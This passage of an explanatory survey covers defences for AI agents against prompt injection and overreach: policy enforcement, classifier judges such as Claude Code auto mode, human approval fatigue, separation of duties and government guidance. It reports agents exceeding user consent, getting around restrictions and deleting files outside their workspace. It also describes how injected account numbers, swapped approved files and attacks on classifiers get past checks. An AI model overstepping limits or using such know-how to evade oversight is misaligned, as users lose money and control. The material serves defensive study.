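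Without any updates, the first policy reduced the AgentDojo figure to 2.5%. Most of the protection therefore came from rules the model wrote before reading any outside text. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded, but the researchers assumed the reviewer was alert to security and would refuse unrestricted access to a payment tool. Such reviews would not take long, because only 6% of updates were expansions.

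The researchers also attacked the update step, but this raised the success rate only slightly. They left out two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because Progent isn't designed to stop an attack that stays within what the task requires. Text that changes only the agent's written answer is also outside its scope.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. It also warns that hostile text could cause an update to loosen the limits. The solver detects such updates, but this helps only if whoever approves them rejects the bad ones.

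### From a sentence to a tool call

Dana's request to pay this week's Acme invoice leaves several things unclear. "This week's" could mean the invoice that arrived this week or the one due this week. She may or may not want to pay a late fee, and Acme may have sent two invoices. A rule about the supplier, account and amount in a payment call cannot determine what she meant.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a semantic gap between the level at which people state a policy and the level at which software enforces it. Older systems have layers in between. An operating system controls which files a browser may write, while the browser, which has information about websites, controls which cookies go to each site. An agent instead turns a sentence directly into tool calls. The developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs in advance because the app does a fixed set of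 jobs, but an agent's job changes with every request.

If *N* is the user's policy in plain language and *P* is the formal version, the translation is correct when both give the same answer for every action *a* in every situation *s* that the agent could reach:

*N* permits *a* in *s* ⟺ *P* permits *a* in *s*

Nobody can check this directly, because plain language is ambiguous and any program that decided what *N* permits would sometimes be wrong. The paper divides the difficulty into three research problems. The first is to define the terms a request relies on, such as "sensitive" or "trusted site". The second is to find restricted forms of requests and rules that software can compare reliably. The third is to build translators with a known limit on how far the rules can depart from the request.

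A small firm can solve part of the first problem with a list of suppliers, which software can check to see who counts as an "existing supplier", but the firm has no comparable list of what counts as "harmful".

### A second model as judge

A model that judges each action can read the request in plain language, so nobody has to translate it into rules. But if the judge also reads the emails, the security check again mixes instructions and data in one channel, and the outsider's text can mislead the judge the same way it misled the agent.

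Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a judge designed to avoid this. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, reviews the coding agent's riskier actions in place of the user. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the tools' results because hostile text arrives through them, and the agent's explanations because the agent could use them to talk the classifier into a bad decision. A separate detector scans the tools' results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

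Under this arrangement, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. For the invoice assistant, the classifier would receive Dana's request and a payment call with an account number. It could not tell Acme's number from the outsider's without the emails and the supplier records, but if it received the emails, their text could influence its decision. Ordinary software avoids both problems by comparing the number with the firm's records.

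The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. In Anthropic's tests, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user wanted. The 17% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only about nine misses.

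In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user who asks Claude to clean up a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues more generally that nobody can prove a model judge will apply the intended policy, because no formal specification defines which actions the judge should allow.

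### What people approve

Users know best what they meant, but people who see many permission prompts stop reading them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention when asked about the whole task.

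Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

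The difference is too large to dismiss, but the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. Engineers who maintain a live payment system would probably read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because auto mode lets its agent work longer without interruption.

Some prompts are also hard to judge, however carefully people read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of the reports, and in 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command without its effect on the user's files. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, may look routine even though the script can contain any code.

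*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people do better if they decide in advance what an agent may do. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised an agent through the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on a model's review, and the third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

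The group that set rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions, 20.1 percentage points below the group that approved each action and 14.5 points below the group with a model's review. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants had approved 133 at the prompt. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but didn't reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

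In Yan's study, having people approve each action worked slightly better than having a model review it, but in Anthropic's study, the classifier did far better than people. One likely reason is that Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts about everyday matters, while a programmer may see hundreds in a day. The studies also used different tasks and model reviewers, so they don't show how many prompts are too many.

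### Consent to one exact action

The approval prompt should show Dana that the payment is for 1,200 and which account it would go to, with a warning that this isn't the account on file for Acme and that the account number came from an email. The tool name `make_payment` alone gives her almost no information. Ordinary software should produce the warning from the records, because the agent's summary could repeat the outsider's claims.

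Even a clear prompt about one action may not show what several actions will do together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) shows that a series of permitted actions can produce a result the user has forbidden. Suppose Dana has ruled out payments to new accounts, but the assistant may correct supplier records and pay the accounts listed in them. If it replaces Acme's account number and then pays Acme, each step is permitted, but the money goes to a new account.

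The paper proposes that an approval screen restate what the user wanted, apply to one exact action, show the combined effect of the steps so far and let the user check its claims. In a test, people made fewer unsafe approvals, understood more and decided faster with such a screen than with a log containing the same evidence, but the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in unsafe approvals.

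*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reaches a compatible conclusion. The practitioners cared whether an action matched what they wanted, whether they could undo it, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened. The paper recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user requested, and keep limits in place when the agent changes its plan.

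### Separate roles for proposing and approving

Many accounts departments don't let the person who enters a supplier's bank details also approve payments to that supplier. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this principle to an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. A planner proposes an action. A policy gate, ordinary software with 17 rules, allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. An executor carries out approved actions, and an auditor reviews the log.

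Jing tested the design with 313 cases, assuming that an attacker already controlled the agent. The table gives the results for 117 attempts to get dangerous commands past the checks and for 54 ordinary tasks.

| Protection | Dangerous commands permitted | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.3% | 0% |
| A gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
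| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox produced much of the improvement and all of the refusals. The gate allowed the agent to write to a temporary folder as well as its workspace, but the sandbox allowed only the workspace, so some tasks passed the gate and then failed. A firm could prevent some of the refusals by giving the gate and the sandbox the same boundaries.

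The 7.7% comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran the relevant commands against the real sandbox, 5 of 66 (7.6%) had an effect. But these weren't the five that the simulation had predicted, so the close match between the two rates is partly luck. One of the commands that had an effect deleted a file on another drive, outside the area where the agent was supposed to work.

The study also shows why an approval must apply to one exact action. An early version checked only the description of an approved action, so an agent could get a file approved, replace its contents and run the replacement. In a live test, two of seven such swaps deleted a decoy file. Jing then made the executor compare the file's hash with the approved file's hash just before running it, which raised the share of blocked attacks of this general kind from 61.3% to 90.3%. An early version also let an agent use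 an approval twice, so Jing made each approval valid only once.

When eight processes wrote to the log at the same time, it lost 31% of the records. A lock fixed this but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

Jing told three current models to require approval before any dangerous action, and counted 78.1% of the dangerous operations as permitted. That count includes requests for approval, because Jing assumed that an unattended agent would grant its own request. A model that followed the instruction perfectly could therefore count as a failure. The figure is a good reason not to let agents approve their own actions, but it is weak evidence that the models ignored the instruction.

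Separate roles also offer little protection if agents can approve one another's requests. A second model that reads the same mailbox as the invoice assistant could accept the outsider's account number for the same reason. A check against the supplier records would be more independent, as long as the assistant cannot edit them.

### Products that combine several checks

Current coding agents combine most of these methods. Claude Code has rules that allow an action, forbid it or make the agent ask first, and administrators can set them for a whole organisation. It applies these rules before the classifier reviews an action, and it can also run commands in a sandbox. Yan notes that OpenAI's Codex also combines approval settings, fixed rules and a sandbox.

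In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier approves or blocks actions, but the user has to take over approval if it blocks three in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode also sets aside users' broadest "allow" rules, such as one that permits any Python command, because they would let dangerous commands skip the classifier. The classifier is designed never to approve attempts to send code or secrets outside.

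Each layer can compensate for a weakness in another. A fixed rule can stop an action that the classifier would misclassify, and the classifier can flag a command that no rule covers. A sandbox limits the damage if both fail. But it needs new settings whenever the agent gets a new ability, and giving the agent network access weakens the isolation.

### Whether better models make strict limits unnecessary

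*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers must treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats a program. A user's request is ambiguous, so permissions that depend on a model's reading of it are unreliable. The same model can also behave differently between runs, and an attacker can look for inputs that change its behaviour. Adding a second model as a guard doesn't remove the problem, because attackers can develop one attack for the agent and another for the guard, then combine them.

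The best evidence on the other side comes from tests of recent models. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. Attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average even with all permission checks off, and none succeeded with auto mode on. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Progent's tests also suggest that a policy has fewer attacks to prevent when the model is more resistant. Without protection, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 39.9% against the older GPT-4o.

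Strict limits make an agent less useful even when no one is attacking it. In some tests, CaMeL and L3M completed far fewer tasks than agents without their restrictions. People also switch off protections that get in their way. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. A somewhat unreliable judge may therefore prevent more harm than a strict system if people are more willing to leave the judge on.

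Defenders of strict limits can answer that Trajectory Labs used attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and didn't adapt them to the models it tested. In a separate exercise, Apollo Research attacked the auto mode classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The strengthened classifier still missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%.

Limits also hinder some jobs more than others. Fixing every step in advance can ruin an agent's ability to find bugs, but an invoice assistant that can pay only accounts on file will still pay most of the firm's bills.

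The two sides are closer than these arguments suggest. Anthropic recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and its *Auto mode for Claude Code* advises them to run auto mode in isolated environments. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that better models can greatly reduce successful attacks, and it supports letting models plan while independent software checks their actions. The two sides still disagree about whether a model's judgment can be the last check before an action with serious consequences. A payment doesn't need to depend on that judgment, because the firm can state exactly what condition must be met. But nobody may have a suitable rule for an unfamiliar shell command, and the realistic alternative to a model is often a tired human reviewer.

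Another objection is that a capable agent will find faults in the software meant to confine it. In the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, agents got around real restrictions without any outside attacker. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that the restrictions were incomplete, not that containment is impossible. It adds that explicit rules have advantages over a model's judgment: people can explain a decision by pointing to a rule, check the software against a specification, and tighten a policy without accidentally permitting something it used to forbid.

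This reply is reasonable, but it could excuse any failure, since a critic can always find the missing check after a breach. Jing's experience supports both sides. The system had four serious defects, and Jing found all of them by running tests rather than by reviewing the design. One was a coding error that made the system look stricter than intended, because it refused actions it should have considered. A capable agent might have found such defects first. But once Jing had found a defect, Jing could repair it and repeat the test to show that the same attack no longer worked, whereas retraining a model gives no comparable assurance about a particular input.

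### What government agencies recommend

On April 30, 2026, cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance (NSA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. It also advises them to start small and expand an agent's access gradually as they learn how it behaves.

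The agencies say that system designers or operators, not the agent, must decide when an action needs human approval. A person should approve high-impact actions before they happen, especially those that are hard to reverse. An agent should have only the permissions its task requires and should not be able to change them. A central service should check the agent's identity and authorization at every request, because a decision made when the agent started may be out of date.

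The agencies also recommend separating roles, so that one component coordinates, one reads and one acts. They suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human also approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents helps only if the agents don't all read the same hostile text.

The guidance supports both better models and stricter software. It recommends an instruction hierarchy, filters for injected text and a second agent to check new tasks, as well as sandboxes and fixed limits. Until the technology and its standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise containment and the ability to undo mistakes over efficiency.

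The advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, taken literally, would rule out an assistant that can pay any account from the firm's funds. The firm could still let an assistant read the invoices and prepare the payments, and might decide that a small payment to an account on file is low-risk enough for the assistant to make on its own.
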